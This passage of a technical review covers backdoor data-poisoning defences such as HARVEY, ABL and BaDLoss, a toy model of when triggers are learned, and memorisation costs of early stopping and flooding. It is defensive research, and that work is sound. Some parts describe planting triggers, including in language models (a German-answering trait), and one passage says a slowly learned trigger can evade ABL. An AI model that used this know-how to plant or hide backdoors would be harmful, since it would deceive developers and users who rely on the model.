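3. **Rescuing clean examples.** By the end, the reference model is so biased towards the attacker's class that most clean examples of that class look suspicious. The reference model from the first round can still tell many of them apart from poison. The defender uses it to split the final suspected set once more and returns the examples with high loss to the clean set.
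4. **Final training.** The defender trains a new network for 100 epochs on the clean set and discards the rest.

Each split affects the accuracy of the next. If 10% of a dataset is poisoned and all the poison falls in the half with the lowest loss, that half, the suspected set, is 20% poisoned. The network learns the trigger more strongly from this set, which makes the next split more accurate. The feedback could also make later splits less accurate. If the network learns an attack so slowly that most of the poison lands in the high-loss half, the reference model begins by unlearning the backdoor it is supposed to detect.

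For the split, HARVEY uses reverse cross-entropy, which for a single labelled example equals

*C*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability of the given label and *C* is a constant. Unlike ordinary cross-entropy, −ln *p*, it has an upper limit, so the defender can place the threshold halfway, at *C*/2. This means that the reference model suspects every example whose given label has a probability above one half.

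Reverse cross-entropy and ordinary cross-entropy rank examples in exactly the same order, because both depend only on *p* and fall as it rises, although the paper presents reverse cross-entropy as better at separating clean and poisoned examples. The resulting splits differ because of where the threshold falls. In the paper's comparison, the threshold for ordinary cross-entropy was 5.0, which corresponds to a probability of only 0.007, so the defence discards any clean example whose label the reference model gives even a 1% chance. This may explain why clean accuracy was between three and nine points lower in that test. A threshold of 0.693 would have given the same split as the probability rule.

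### How well HARVEY works

The researchers tested HARVEY on six attacks, mostly at a poisoning rate of 10%. Without a defence, the average attack success rate (ASR) was above 99% in every set-up. The table shows averages calculated from the results for individual attacks. Tiny-ImageNet is a 200-class subset of ImageNet with smaller images.

| Network and dataset | ASR, ABL | ASR, HARVEY | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, ABL | Accuracy, HARVEY |
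|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-16-1, CIFAR-10 | 5.54% | 1.19% | 89.83% | 82.82% | 88.91% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.86% | 0.76% | 93.77% | 88.56% | 93.48% |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 34.83% | under 0.01% | 97.25% | 93.30% | 96.57% |
| ResNet-34, Tiny-ImageNet | 16.95% | 0.11% | 56.98% | 47.17% | 57.08% |

HARVEY's ASR never exceeded 2% in these tests, and its accuracy was within a point of an undefended network's. ABL had an advantage in the comparison, because the researchers tried several floors for each attack and kept the best result. ABL's average ASRs are high mainly because it failed almost completely in three cases: Blend on Tiny-ImageNet, Blend on GTSRB, and WaNet on GTSRB.

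HARVEY finds nearly all the poisoned images but also flags some clean ones. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it isolated all 5,000 images poisoned by Blend and about 2,200 clean ones, roughly 5% of the clean data. For the other attacks on that network, it found at least 98.5% of the poisoned images, and 56% to 75% of the images it isolated were poisoned. On unpoisoned datasets, HARVEY lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 1.3 points.

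In another test, the attacker added many copies of one clean image, hoping that the reference model would learn to recognise the copies instead of the trigger. HARVEY then discarded more clean data, and accuracy dropped to between 88% and 92%, partly because the copies had replaced other clean images. The attack success rate stayed below 3%.

None of the six attacks is a strong test of the premise that poisoned examples have a low loss. The experiments don't include Narcissus or a partial backdoor, for which Gao and colleagues recorded higher losses on poisoned images than on clean ones. They also test only one backdoor at a time, and HARVEY might, like ABL, detect only the easiest trigger when a dataset contains several.

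HARVEY is sensitive to its settings, although the paper criticises ABL for the same problem. When the floor in the second stage was raised from 0.01 to 0.02, the method began to put poisoned images in the clean set if triggers varied from image to image. Raising the strength of unlearning from 0.01 to 0.015 also reduced accuracy or made the split less reliable. One setting worked for all the attacks in the paper, but this sensitivity leaves little margin for an attack that behaves differently.

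### What each method needs

None of these methods requires the defender to know the poisoning rate, but each assumes something about how much poison there is or how it behaves.

| Method | Trusted clean examples | Training before the final network | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaDLoss | 250 | 30% of a normal run | Most poison is among the 40% of examples with the most unusual trajectories |
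| Telltale | None | One full run, plus a small encoder | Losses on poisoned examples fluctuate differently after convergence |
| SEEP | None | One short fine-tuning run | The most confident 1% are mostly poisoned, and other poison lies near them |
| Adaptively splitting | A small set | Several rounds | A model of the clean task fits poison poorly |
| HARVEY | None | 20 epochs on all the data, then 20 rounds on parts of it | Most poison is in the half of the data with the lowest loss |

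The extra computation is moderate. On CIFAR-10, HARVEY took 0.95 hours in total, compared with 0.52 for ordinary training and 0.56 for ABL. BaDLoss has to store a loss for every example at every epoch, which took only 72 megabytes for ImageNet.

For a defender who expects a single backdoor with an easily learned trigger, HARVEY has the best evidence, because networks retrained on the data it cleaned had a very low ASR. BaDLoss is the only one of these methods with published tests on many backdoors at once, but it lowers accuracy by several points even when the dataset is clean. Telltale may handle slowly learned attacks while discarding almost no clean data. Its results would be more convincing if someone trained new networks on the datasets it has cleaned and measured how often the triggers still work.

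## What decides whether a poisoned example is learned early or late

Studies disagree on whether networks learn poisoned examples before or after clean ones. RoBERTa learned its task before it learned a trigger. Image classifiers trained from random weights fitted the poisoned images faster in all nine attacks that Li and colleagues tried, and both orders occurred on a single dataset in the BaDLoss tests. The studies differ in the strength of the trigger, the number of examples that carry it, whether it agrees with the true label, whether the network was pre-trained, the learning rate and the network's size, and any of these could explain the disagreement. A very small model shows how the first three factors might trade off.

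### A model with two features

The following logistic model is an invented illustration, not a description of any real network. It has two equally common classes, +1 and −1, and every input consists of two numbers. One is a natural feature, which equals *a* for class +1 and −*a* for class −1. The other is the trigger, which equals *s* when present and 0 otherwise. An attacker takes a share *p* of all the examples from class −1, adds the trigger and changes their labels to +1. (In this section *p* is the poisoning rate, not a probability.)

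The classifier's score, or logit, is *w*₁ times the natural feature plus *w*₂ times the trigger, with no bias term. A positive score means class +1. The weights start at zero, so every label has a probability of one half and every example pulls on the weights with the same factor of ½. Averaged over the dataset, the weights therefore start to grow at these rates:

*w*₁: ½*a*(1 − 2*p*)  *w*₂: ½*ps*

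To find how fast an example's score moves towards its given label, multiply these rates by its inputs. Ignoring the small term 2*p*, this gives

clean example: ½*a*²  poisoned example: ½(*ps*² − *a*²)

The trigger strength is squared because a stronger trigger both makes *w*₂ grow faster and multiplies *w*₂ by a larger input, while the poisoning rate appears only once.

| What happens early in training | Condition | *p* = 1% | *p* = 10% |
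|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier moves towards the attacker's label | *ps*² > *a*² | *s* > 10*a* | *s* > 3.2*a* |
| It learns the poisoned examples faster than the clean ones | *ps*² > 2*a*² | *s* > 14*a* | *s* > 4.5*a* |

Keeping the ignored term lowers the thresholds at 10% to 2.8*a* and 4.0*a*, and hardly changes those at 1%.

Both of the opposed views can hold in this model. With *p* = 1% and *s* = 5*a*, *ps*² is a quarter of *a*². At first the classifier learns to favour the poisoned examples' true class, and the probability it gives the attacker's label drops to about 0.33. As it fits the clean examples, their influence on training shrinks and the poisoned examples' influence grows. The attacker's label becomes more probable than the true one when the classifier gives the clean examples' labels a probability of about 0.94. A defender who stopped training before then would have a useful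 classifier without a working backdoor. With *s* = 20*a*, however, the classifier learns the poisoned examples three times as fast as the clean ones from the start, so stopping early would not help.

### Trigger strength and poisoning rate

*BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, comes closest to testing these two factors. The researchers trained a variant of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, first varying the poisoning rate with the Blend trigger at a fixed strength, then varying the strength of the Blend and SIG triggers with 10% of the images poisoned. In most cases the loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and it fell faster when either factor was higher.

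The network was less likely to misclassify an image it had previously got right if the image was poisoned than if it was clean, but only when the poisoning rate and strength were both high enough, as one would expect if the product of the two matters. Gradients from poisoned images were larger than those from clean images and agreed more closely in direction, but at a poisoning rate of 0.1% there were too few poisoned images to dominate the updates.

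BadNets was an exception. The loss on its poisoned images fell more slowly than the clean loss, although the backdoor worked well by the end. The researchers suspect that augmentation slowed the learning, because random changes to the training images can disrupt a small patch. This might explain why Li and colleagues' network learned BadNets within two epochs, since they trained undefended networks without augmentation. If so, augmentation may be another cause of late learning, and it would act like a smaller *s* in the two-feature model.

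The exponent on the trigger's strength is less certain, because the two-feature model cannot change its features during training. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analysed a single neuron whose score can include the square of a learned feature. Without that term, the attack's success depended on the poisoning rate times the square of the trigger's strength, as in the model above. When the term was included and the learned feature lined up with the trigger, success depended on the rate times the fourth power of the strength. An attacker who poisons a hundredth as many examples then needs a trigger only 3.2 times as strong, instead of ten times.

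In their test based on MNIST images of 3s and 8s, with 1% of one class poisoned and the same trigger, the attack success rate was 0.97 with the squared feature and 0.15 without it. Both rates are for the fully trained model, so they don't show when the model learns the trigger. But if the same amplification occurs during training, real networks will learn triggers early at lower strengths than the table suggests.

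Seddik and Seddik present their result as a possible mechanism for Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant across model sizes, but it explains only part of that finding. Souly and colleagues' largest model had about a twentieth of the poisoning rate of their smallest. The fourth-power law would therefore require a trigger about twice as strong for the largest model, but they used the same trigger for every model.

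*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned data with clean data can make a language model learn a planted trait, such as answering in German, *more* strongly. The clean examples helped most when they closely resembled the poisoned ones but lacked both the trigger and the trait. In nine settings, removing the trigger names from all the examples reduced German answers to 0%, even where the rate had been above 90%. Contrast with the clean examples presumably helps the model connect the trait to the trigger. At very low poisoning rates, however, once a batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average, more clean data weakened the trait. These results concern how strongly a model learns the poison rather than when, but they make it unlikely that the poisoning rate alone decides either.

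### When the trigger agrees with the label

The natural feature is evidence against the attacker's label in a dirty-label attack, but evidence for it in a clean-label attack unless the attacker damages the feature. The two-feature model can also account for this difference by comparing how fast the classifier learns each kind of poisoned example.

| Poisoned example | Learned faster than clean examples if |
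|---|---|
| True label, natural feature intact | *s* > 0 |
| True label, natural feature erased | *ps*² > *a*² |
| Changed label | *ps*² > 2*a*² |

In the first row, the image and the trigger both support the label, so the poisoned example has a low loss from the start, however weak the trigger is. The backdoor may still not work at that point, because a triggered image from another class has a natural feature that opposes the trigger. A low loss on clean-label poison therefore does not prove that the network has learned the backdoor.

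Damaging the image, as many clean-label attacks do, can delay learning. The label-consistent attack (LC), for example, combines a patch with misleading noise. In the *BackdoorBench* experiments, ABL isolated 500 low-loss images from a CIFAR-10 training set attacked with LC. At a 5% poisoning rate, none of the 500 was poisoned, although random selection would have found about 25. At 10%, all 500 were poisoned, so doubling the rate moved some poisoned images from among the last learned to among the first.

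The change at 10% may be due both to the greater number of triggers and to the lack of unpoisoned images in the target class. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, so a clean-label attack on 10% of the whole dataset puts the trigger on every image in the target class. The trigger is then probably the easiest way for the network to recognise that class.

*Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also found different training dynamics for different attacks. It tracked the *mutual information* (how much one quantity reveals about another) between the last hidden layer and both the input and the network's predictions, with separate estimates for each class and for the poisoned images. It also plotted how the images grouped together in that layer. The table describes these groups for CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate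 of 10%, or 25% of the target class for LC.

| Attack | Poisoned images early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Quickly form their own group | Split into subgroups |
| Blend | Quickly form a compact group | Stay apart from the target class |
| WaNet | Mix with clean images | Gradually separate into a loose group |
| LC | Scatter among the clean classes | Merge with the target class |

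This fits the idea that a conspicuous trigger takes effect early and a subtle one later. It also fits the suggestion about augmentation, because these networks were trained without augmentation and BadNets poison separated quickly. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues lowered the poisoning rates to 1% (for LC, 10% of the target class), the last layer was less informative about the network's predictions on BadNets and LC poison, which they interpret as lower confidence.

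The evidence is indirect, however. The groups appear in two-dimensional plots of a layer with hundreds of dimensions, and such plots can distort distances. The study also added random noise to the networks' layers to make mutual information measurable. It didn't check whether groups that separate early also have a low loss early, and they might not.

### Pre-training, learning rate and network size

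Pre-training might change the order by changing the relative sizes of *a* and *s*. A pre-trained language model already represents whether a review is favourable, which corresponds to a large *a*, but its initial representation of a nonsense word is weak. A network with random weights starts without useful representations for its task. This would explain why RoBERTa learned inserted words late while image classifiers usually learned triggers early. It would also fit the failure of moderate fitting against the syntactic attack on AG News, if paraphrasing gave those articles a large *s*. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has measured *a* and *s* in these models.

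Pre-training does not make every kind of poison less effective. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) looked for the smallest set of poisoned examples that could change a network's output on one chosen image. The attack needed only 8% of the poisoned examples when the network was trained from scratch, but around 90% in transfer learning, which starts from a pre-trained network. The paper's explanation is that attackers rarely manage to imitate the chosen image's gradient across all the weights of a network trained from scratch. The two figures seem to come from different attacks, and they measure effectiveness, not timing. But they suggest that a pre-trained network can give an attacker more influence per example.

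Changing the learning rate does not change the order of learning in the two-feature model, because it multiplies the growth of both weights equally. A lower rate only acts like fewer steps, as in the least-squares model. In a deep network, though, large steps could change the order. Testing this would require comparing runs with different learning rates but the same product of learning rate and number of steps.

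The size and flexibility of the network were among the factors that Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021) studied in *Backdoor Learning Curves*. They minimised

loss on clean data + β × loss on poisoned data + λ × size of the weights

and raised β from 0 to 1. They call a model quick to learn a backdoor if its loss on triggered test images falls at a low β. Larger or more visible triggers, more poisoned examples and a weaker penalty λ all made the loss fall sooner. For some simple classifiers, they found penalties strong enough to keep out the backdoor while accuracy on ordinary images stayed high, though a stronger trigger left fewer such settings.

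This kind of speed differs from speed in training time. For each β, the simple classifiers train until they reach the best weights, so the curve describes how much influence the poison needs, not how many epochs it takes. For neural networks, Cinà and colleagues used the number of epochs as a stand-in for flexibility. They fine-tuned two pre-trained networks on Imagenette:

| Network | Images poisoned | ASR after 10 epochs | ASR after 50 epochs |
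|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5% | 41.63% | 52.56% |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 71.97% | 80.67% |
| ResNet-18 | 15% | 88.04% | 88.93% |
| ResNet-50 | 15% | 94.40% | 95.09% |

Clean accuracy was above 95% in every case. The larger network and the higher poisoning rate made far more difference than training five times as long. At 15% poisoning, the pre-trained networks had almost fully learned the backdoor by the tenth epoch, so pre-training alone does not ensure that a model learns a trigger late. The table has no measurements from the first few epochs, so we can't tell whether the networks learned the task or the backdoor first.

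### Anomaly or strongest feature

The disagreement over timing resembles an older one about what poisoned data look like. Hayase and colleagues (2021) treated poisoned examples as anomalies. Their defence, SPECTRE, looks for outliers in a network's internal representations, using a covariance estimate that a minority of bad examples cannot easily distort. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) object that a trigger is a feature like any other. They pasted realistic hats onto some cats in ImageNet without changing the labels, and the hats then worked as a trigger for "cat". ImageNet also contains a natural trigger: adding a tennis ball to an unrelated image can make a network predict "tennis ball". They argue that no method can separate a backdoor from a legitimate feature without some assumption about the data or the attack.

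Their own assumption is that the trigger is the *strongest* feature in the dataset. For a feature that appears in *k* training examples, they define its strength as

*g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

where *g*(*k*) is the model's average output on examples with that feature that were not in its training set. The output here is the margin by which the given label's score leads. To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 small networks on random parts of CIFAR-10. They then removed the examples that seemed to share the strongest feature, usually 10% of the dataset, and trained a new network.

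The table gives accuracy on triggered images, judged by their true labels, so a higher figure means a weaker backdoor.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | No defence | SPECTRE | Removing the strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, 1.5% poisoned | 19.90% | 20.17% | 85.06% |
| Dirty-label, another set-up, 1.5% poisoned | 49.57% | 45.32% | 84.11% |
| Clean-label, 1.5% poisoned | 75.58% | 80.65% | 83.72% |
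| Clean-label, 5% poisoned | 41.89% | 51.18% | 84.79% |

SPECTRE had little effect in these tests, but a rival team ran them on its own small network. An existing defence, which assumes that poisoned data do not improve accuracy on clean data, did about as well as the strongest-feature defence on all four attacks without training 100,000 networks, so the results don't prove that the strongest-feature assumption is the only good one.

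A backdoor's strength in this sense can fall as the backdoor becomes easier to learn, so the strongest feature is not necessarily the one that a network learns first. With 5% of the images poisoned in a dirty-label attack, Khaddaj and colleagues found a strength of almost zero when they trained on half the data. Those halves already contained about 1,250 poisoned images, so one more made no difference. The feature became measurably strong again only when they trained on 30% of the data. Evidence from *BackdoorBench* suggests, however, that a higher poisoning rate should make a network learn the trigger sooner.

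Both descriptions can fit the same poisoned example, as with the frog images that share a white square and a wrong label. In the two-feature model, which one dominates early in training depends on the ratio of *ps*² to *a*².

### Poison that covers the whole dataset

Timing also matters for other kinds of poison. People who want to stop others from training on their images can add small distortions before publishing them, so that a network trained on these *unlearnable* images does badly on ordinary ones. The labels stay correct, but the distortions provide a simpler way to predict them than the content of the images does. Once a network fits the labels by using the distortions, its gradients become small, so it learns little about the content.

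Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, asked whether early stopping defeats these distortions. They trained a ResNet-18 on 25 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs each, and recorded both the final accuracy on ordinary test images and the best accuracy at any epoch. Here is a selection:

| Distortion | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
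|---|---|---|
| Raises the loss, optimised in 250 steps per image | 57.30% | 8.15% |
| Lowers the loss, optimised for each image | 33.77% | 32.83% |
| Lowers the loss, optimised for each class | 33.22% | 19.19% |
| Four coloured regions, the same for each class | 24.51% | 11.45% |
| 1,024 coloured regions, the same for each class | 66.58% | 11.64% |

Early stopping helps a lot against the first distortion, since accuracy at epoch 8 was seven times the final accuracy. With the four coloured regions, accuracy reached only 24.51% even at the best epoch, although a program can generate the pattern at random without optimisation. The two distortions look almost equally harmful if only final accuracy is compared.

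Across the 25 versions, the sooner the training loss fell below 0.5, the lower the best accuracy tended to be. This is only a correlation, and many of the versions are variants of one another. But it is consistent with the reasoning about backdoors, because early stopping protects a network only from what it has not yet learned. Flooding should have the same weakness, since the network may already rely on the distortions by the time the loss reaches the floor.

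Sandoval-Segura and colleagues therefore advise designing such distortions so that networks learn them quickly. An attacker who plants a backdoor and expects the defender to use ABL would instead prefer a trigger that the network learns slowly.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A controlled experiment would vary trigger strength, poisoning rate, labels (changed or true), initial weights (random or pre-trained), learning rate, network size and augmentation, both one at a time and in combination. After each epoch, the researchers would record the loss of every clean and poisoned example. They would also record the attack success rate (ASR), because a low loss on poisoned data doesn't always mean that the backdoor works. They would compare learning rates at the same product of learning rate and number of steps.

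No published study seems to have tracked clean and poisoned losses through training while varying many of the factors that might decide when a poisoned example is learned. The *BackdoorBench* curves come closest, but they cover only changes in trigger strength and poisoning rate. Cinà and colleagues varied more factors but did not follow the two losses through training. Zhu and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Li and colleagues to pre-training and learning rate, but did not train the same network under both setups on the same poisoned data. That comparison would be informative and take little compute.

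The full experiment would not take very much computing time either. Two settings for each of seven factors make 128 combinations, or 384 runs with three random starts each. An ordinary CIFAR-10 run took 0.52 hours in the HARVEY tests, so the total would be about 200 hours, or more with larger networks.

The results could also test the two-feature model directly. If *ps*² determines the order of learning, doubling the poisoning rate should make the model learn the backdoor earlier by as much as making the trigger 41% stronger would. If Seddik and Seddik's fourth-power law also governs timing, making the trigger 19% stronger should have the same effect as doubling the rate.

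## What limiting memorisation costs on rare and difficult clean examples

Early stopping and flooding can keep a network from fitting wrong labels, but a rare correct example may be hard to distinguish from a mislabelled one during training. A typical training set contains few images similar to a photograph of a hairless cat. A network that has learned what most cats look like may assign the label "cat" a low probability for that photograph, just as it would for a dog mislabelled "cat". If the network never fits the photograph, it will probably misclassify other hairless cats too.

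### Why good accuracy can require memorisation

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) models each class as a mixture of subgroups, a few common and many rare. For a bird species, the subgroups might be photos taken from different angles. The model assumes that a learner can't reliably predict a subgroup's label before seeing an example from it. Some subgroups will appear only once in the training set, and the learner can fit these examples, called *singletons*, only by memorising their labels.

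The benefit of memorising a singleton depends on how common its subgroup is. In a training set of *n* examples, a subgroup that makes up 1/*n* of the data appears once on average, and learning its label improves accuracy by about 1/*n*. If the subgroup is far rarer, learning its label gains almost nothing. Either way, the training set contains only one example from the subgroup, which isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

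The following numbers are adapted from one of Feldman's examples, for two classes and 1,000 training points. Half of the data comes from uncommon subgroups and half from extremely rare ones.

| | Uncommon subgroups | Extremely rare subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Number of subgroups | 500 | 500,000 |
| Share of the data in each | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Expected singletons in the training set | 184 | 500 |
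| Accuracy lost by guessing their labels | 9.2 points | 0.025 points |

Almost all the benefit comes from 184 singletons, but the learner can't identify them, so it has to memorise all 684 labels or lose some of the 9.2 points.

Feldman's theorem covers the general case. With correct labels, a learner's expected error is at least the lowest achievable error plus τ for every singleton it fails to fit, where

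τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

and α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subgroup. This ratio is the expected frequency of a subgroup that has appeared exactly once. It is 0.27/*n* in the example above. Feldman also calculates it for 50,000 examples and 50,000 subgroups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the *i*-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. There τ is about 0.47/*n* and about 17% of the examples are singletons. With ten equally common classes, a learner that fails to fit them loses about seven percentage points, on top of a lowest achievable error of about 15%.

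Label noise weakens the argument for fitting singletons but does not remove it. Fitting a singleton's given label is still the best choice if that label is more likely to be right than any other, but the extra error from not fitting it is multiplied by the difference in probability between the given label and the alternative. Suppose 20% of the labels are replaced by random draws from ten classes. A given label is then right with probability 0.82 and each alternative with probability 0.02, so not fitting it adds 80% as much error as it would with clean labels.

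When a mislabelled example belongs to a large subgroup, the learner can infer the true label from the other examples and gains nothing by memorising the error. Early stopping works well in this case. The theory of early stopping is compatible with Feldman's theory because it concerns large subgroups, whereas Feldman's concerns small ones.

The theorem predicts a substantial loss of accuracy only if much of the data lies in subgroups with frequencies near 1/*n*. It also assumes that the subgroups are so distinct that one reveals little about another. According to the 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, it is unclear how closely such settings resemble typical datasets.

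### Evidence from thousands of networks

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. They define the memorisation of a training example as

(chance that a network trained with the example predicts its label) − (chance that a network trained without it does)

To measure this, they trained 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100, 4,000 for MNIST and 2,000 for ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the data. For any image, they could then compare the networks that had seen it with those that had not. Removing one image at a time would have taken millions of training runs. They used the same networks to measure how much each training image affected the prediction on each test image.

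About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised images were therefore more useful than average, even though some were outliers or had wrong labels.

Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs of one training image and one test image from the same class. The training image had to be memorised (with a score of at least 0.25) and had to raise the chance of classifying the test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points.

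| Dataset | Pairs | Test images affected | Affected by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.33%) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

The CIFAR-100 pairs involve at most 1,015 training images, about 2% of the dataset. Training without them lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 affected test images, accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. Most of these test images depended on a single memorised example, as the theory predicts.

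Some of the pairs are artefacts of how the datasets were collected. When the effect exceeded 40 percentage points, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same set of photographs. But more than 80% of the pairs had smaller effects, and most of those showed similar but separate scenes.

These results seem to conflict with Arpit and colleagues' finding that dropout limits the fit to random labels with little loss of accuracy. Feldman points out that almost all of their regularised networks still fitted the true training labels nearly perfectly but reached a test accuracy of at most 78%. Those networks must have memorised many correct labels, so the experiment doesn't show that a network can do without memorisation.

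### How early stopping and flooding affect small groups

In the least-squares model, early stopping makes small groups harder to learn because a group of nearly identical examples has an eigenvalue proportional to its size. If a group of 500 images has *r* = 0.1, a group of five has *r* = 0.001, the same value as the label errors in the earlier calculation. Stopping early enough to avoid fitting those errors therefore also prevents the model from learning the small group.

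In Zhu and colleagues' experiment with two tasks, lowering the learning rate, which acts much like stopping training earlier, reduced accuracy far more on the rare news articles than on the common film reviews. Feldman and Zhang warn more generally that techniques that limit memorisation, including some that shorten training, will disproportionately affect under-represented groups.

The clearest precedent is differential privacy, a form of training that strictly bounds the effect of any single example. Feldman cites an accuracy of 82.7% on SVHN with differential privacy and 92.8% without it, and other experiments in which accuracy fell more for less common groups. Early stopping sets no such bound, so it may well reduce accuracy less.

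Flooding can make a model unlearn a rare example. Suppose a batch contains 99 common images with a loss of 0.01 each and one rare image with a loss of 3.0. The mean loss is 0.04, so with a floor of 0.05, flooding reverses the gradient step to raise the loss. The reversed step pushes down the score of the rare image's label about 95 times as hard as that of a common image's label. This would be desirable if the rare image's label were wrong, but here it is correct. iFlood, which applies the floor to each example separately, would keep fitting the rare image until its loss reached 0.05.

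### Class-wise flooding

*Class-wise Flooding Regularization for Imbalanced Image Classification* measures these effects by class and proposes lower floors for rarer classes. A class *k* with *N*ₖ of the *N* training examples gets the floor

*b*ₖ = *b*_base × *N*ₖ/*N*

and the method applies it to the loss of each example in that class. The experiments used versions of CIFAR-10 in which the classes shrink steadily in size, until the largest is 10 or 100 times as big as the smallest. The table gives test accuracy for the more unequal version, averaged over three runs. Class weighting, in the last row, is an older method that makes errors on rare classes count more in the loss.

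| Method | Largest class | Second-smallest class | Smallest class | Average of all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.70% | 22.07% | 7.63% | 52.94% |
| Flooding | 91.13% | 23.57% | 7.30% | 52.91% |
| iFlood | 93.47% | 17.07% | 5.97% | 52.56% |
| Class-wise flooding | 90.93% | 20.97% | 9.47% | 53.23% |
| Class weighting | 75.87% | 33.43% | 19.23% | 49.20% |

Uniform flooding did no clear harm to the rare classes. iFlood had the lowest accuracy on both, but the difference may be due to chance, because the standard deviation between runs was as high as 2.5 points for the smallest class and more than six for the second-smallest. In the less unequal version, both flooding and iFlood were slightly more accurate on the smallest class than ordinary training was.

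This was a mild test, because no floor was higher than 0.1. The reported results also came from the model with the best validation performance, so every method benefited from a kind of early stopping. Anti-Backdoor Learning uses a floor of 0.5, and Li and colleagues reported its harm to performance on clean data only as an average over all classes.

Class-wise flooding gained 1.8 points on the smallest class, which is also within the variation between runs. Class weighting helped that class far more, but lowered average accuracy by almost four points. On the more unequal version of CIFAR-100, class-wise flooding raised average accuracy by 0.89 points.

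The formula leaves rare classes almost unregularised. If the largest class has 5,000 images and the smallest has 50, a base level of 0.1 gives floors of about 0.04 and 0.0004. According to the paper, the floor then has no real effect on the smallest classes, which still overfit. More fundamentally, the method has to identify rare examples, and class size is not enough to do this. For example, hairless cats in a large class of cats get the same high floor as all the others.

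### AdaFlood

AdaFlood, which Bae and colleagues designed, sets a separate floor for every example according to how hard its label is to predict:

1. The defender splits the training set into several parts, typically five.
2. For each part, the defender trains an auxiliary network on the other parts, then records the probability *q* that it gives to the label of each example it has not seen.
3. Each example gets the floor θ = −ln[(1 − γ)*q* + γ], where γ is a setting between 0 and 1.
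4. The defender trains the main network on all the data, with each example's loss held near its own floor.

The auxiliary network must not have been trained on the example, because it might then have memorised a wrong label and would rate the example as easy. The setting γ prevents extreme floors. At γ = 1, every floor is zero and training is ordinary. Bae and colleagues show training curves for an image of a horse that networks usually mistake for a cow and for an image wrongly labelled "cat". The table uses invented values of *q* for similar images and adds the probability that the main network gives the label when the loss is at the floor.

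| Image and given label | *q* | Floor, γ = 0.2 | Probability at that floor | Floor, γ = 0.5 | Probability at that floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat, "cat" | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.995 |
| Unusual horse, "horse" | 0.10 | 1.27 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Rat, "cat" | 0.05 | 1.43 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.525 |

With γ = 0.5 or more, a network that brings every example to its floor still predicts every given label, including the wrong ones. With γ = 0.2, it may avoid learning that the rat is a cat, but it may also fail to learn the horse. If *q* is the same for both images, the regulariser treats them the same way at any value of γ.

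AdaFlood sets its highest floors for the examples that Feldman and Zhang would score as most memorised, because both methods test whether networks can predict a label without having trained on it. AdaFlood discourages the network from fitting labels that fail this test, while Feldman's theory implies that fitting some of them is necessary. Class-wise flooding instead lowers the floors for rare classes.

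AdaFlood did not lower average accuracy in Bae and colleagues' tests. With weight decay, it reached 90.82% on CIFAR-10 and 62.31% on CIFAR-100, compared with 90.35% and 61.49% without flooding. The gain on CIFAR-100 is notable because Feldman and Zhang found many useful memorised images there. The researchers chose γ by validation, which may have kept the floors low enough for the network to fit most of those images, and the averages could still hide lower accuracy on small groups. Under added label noise, AdaFlood was clearly better than iFlood only at high noise rates, above about 50% on CIFAR-10 and 30% on the SST-2 film reviews.

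For larger networks, Bae and colleagues save time by training one auxiliary network on all the data, then resetting its last layers and retraining them without the held-out part. They report that resetting only the final layer works about as well. But when Feldman and Zhang retrained only the final layer of a network that had seen all of CIFAR-100, just 38 images had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks. The earlier layers had already placed memorised images close to others with the same label, so retraining only the last layers could make a mislabelled image look easy. Bae and colleagues' quick floors had a rank correlation of 0.63 with floors from 50 separately trained networks, so they only partly preserve the ranking.

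### Area under the margin

Tracking an example's behaviour throughout training might show whether it is hard or mislabelled, which its difficulty at a single moment can't. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses the margin, which is the network's score for the given label minus its highest score for any other label. The area under the margin (AUM) is the average of the margin over the epochs.

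Here is an invented case with a dog of an uncommon breed and a bird mislabelled "dog":

| Epoch | Dog: "dog" score | Dog: highest other score | Margin | Bird: "dog" score | Bird: "bird" score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| **AUM** | | | **1.0** | | | **−2.25** |

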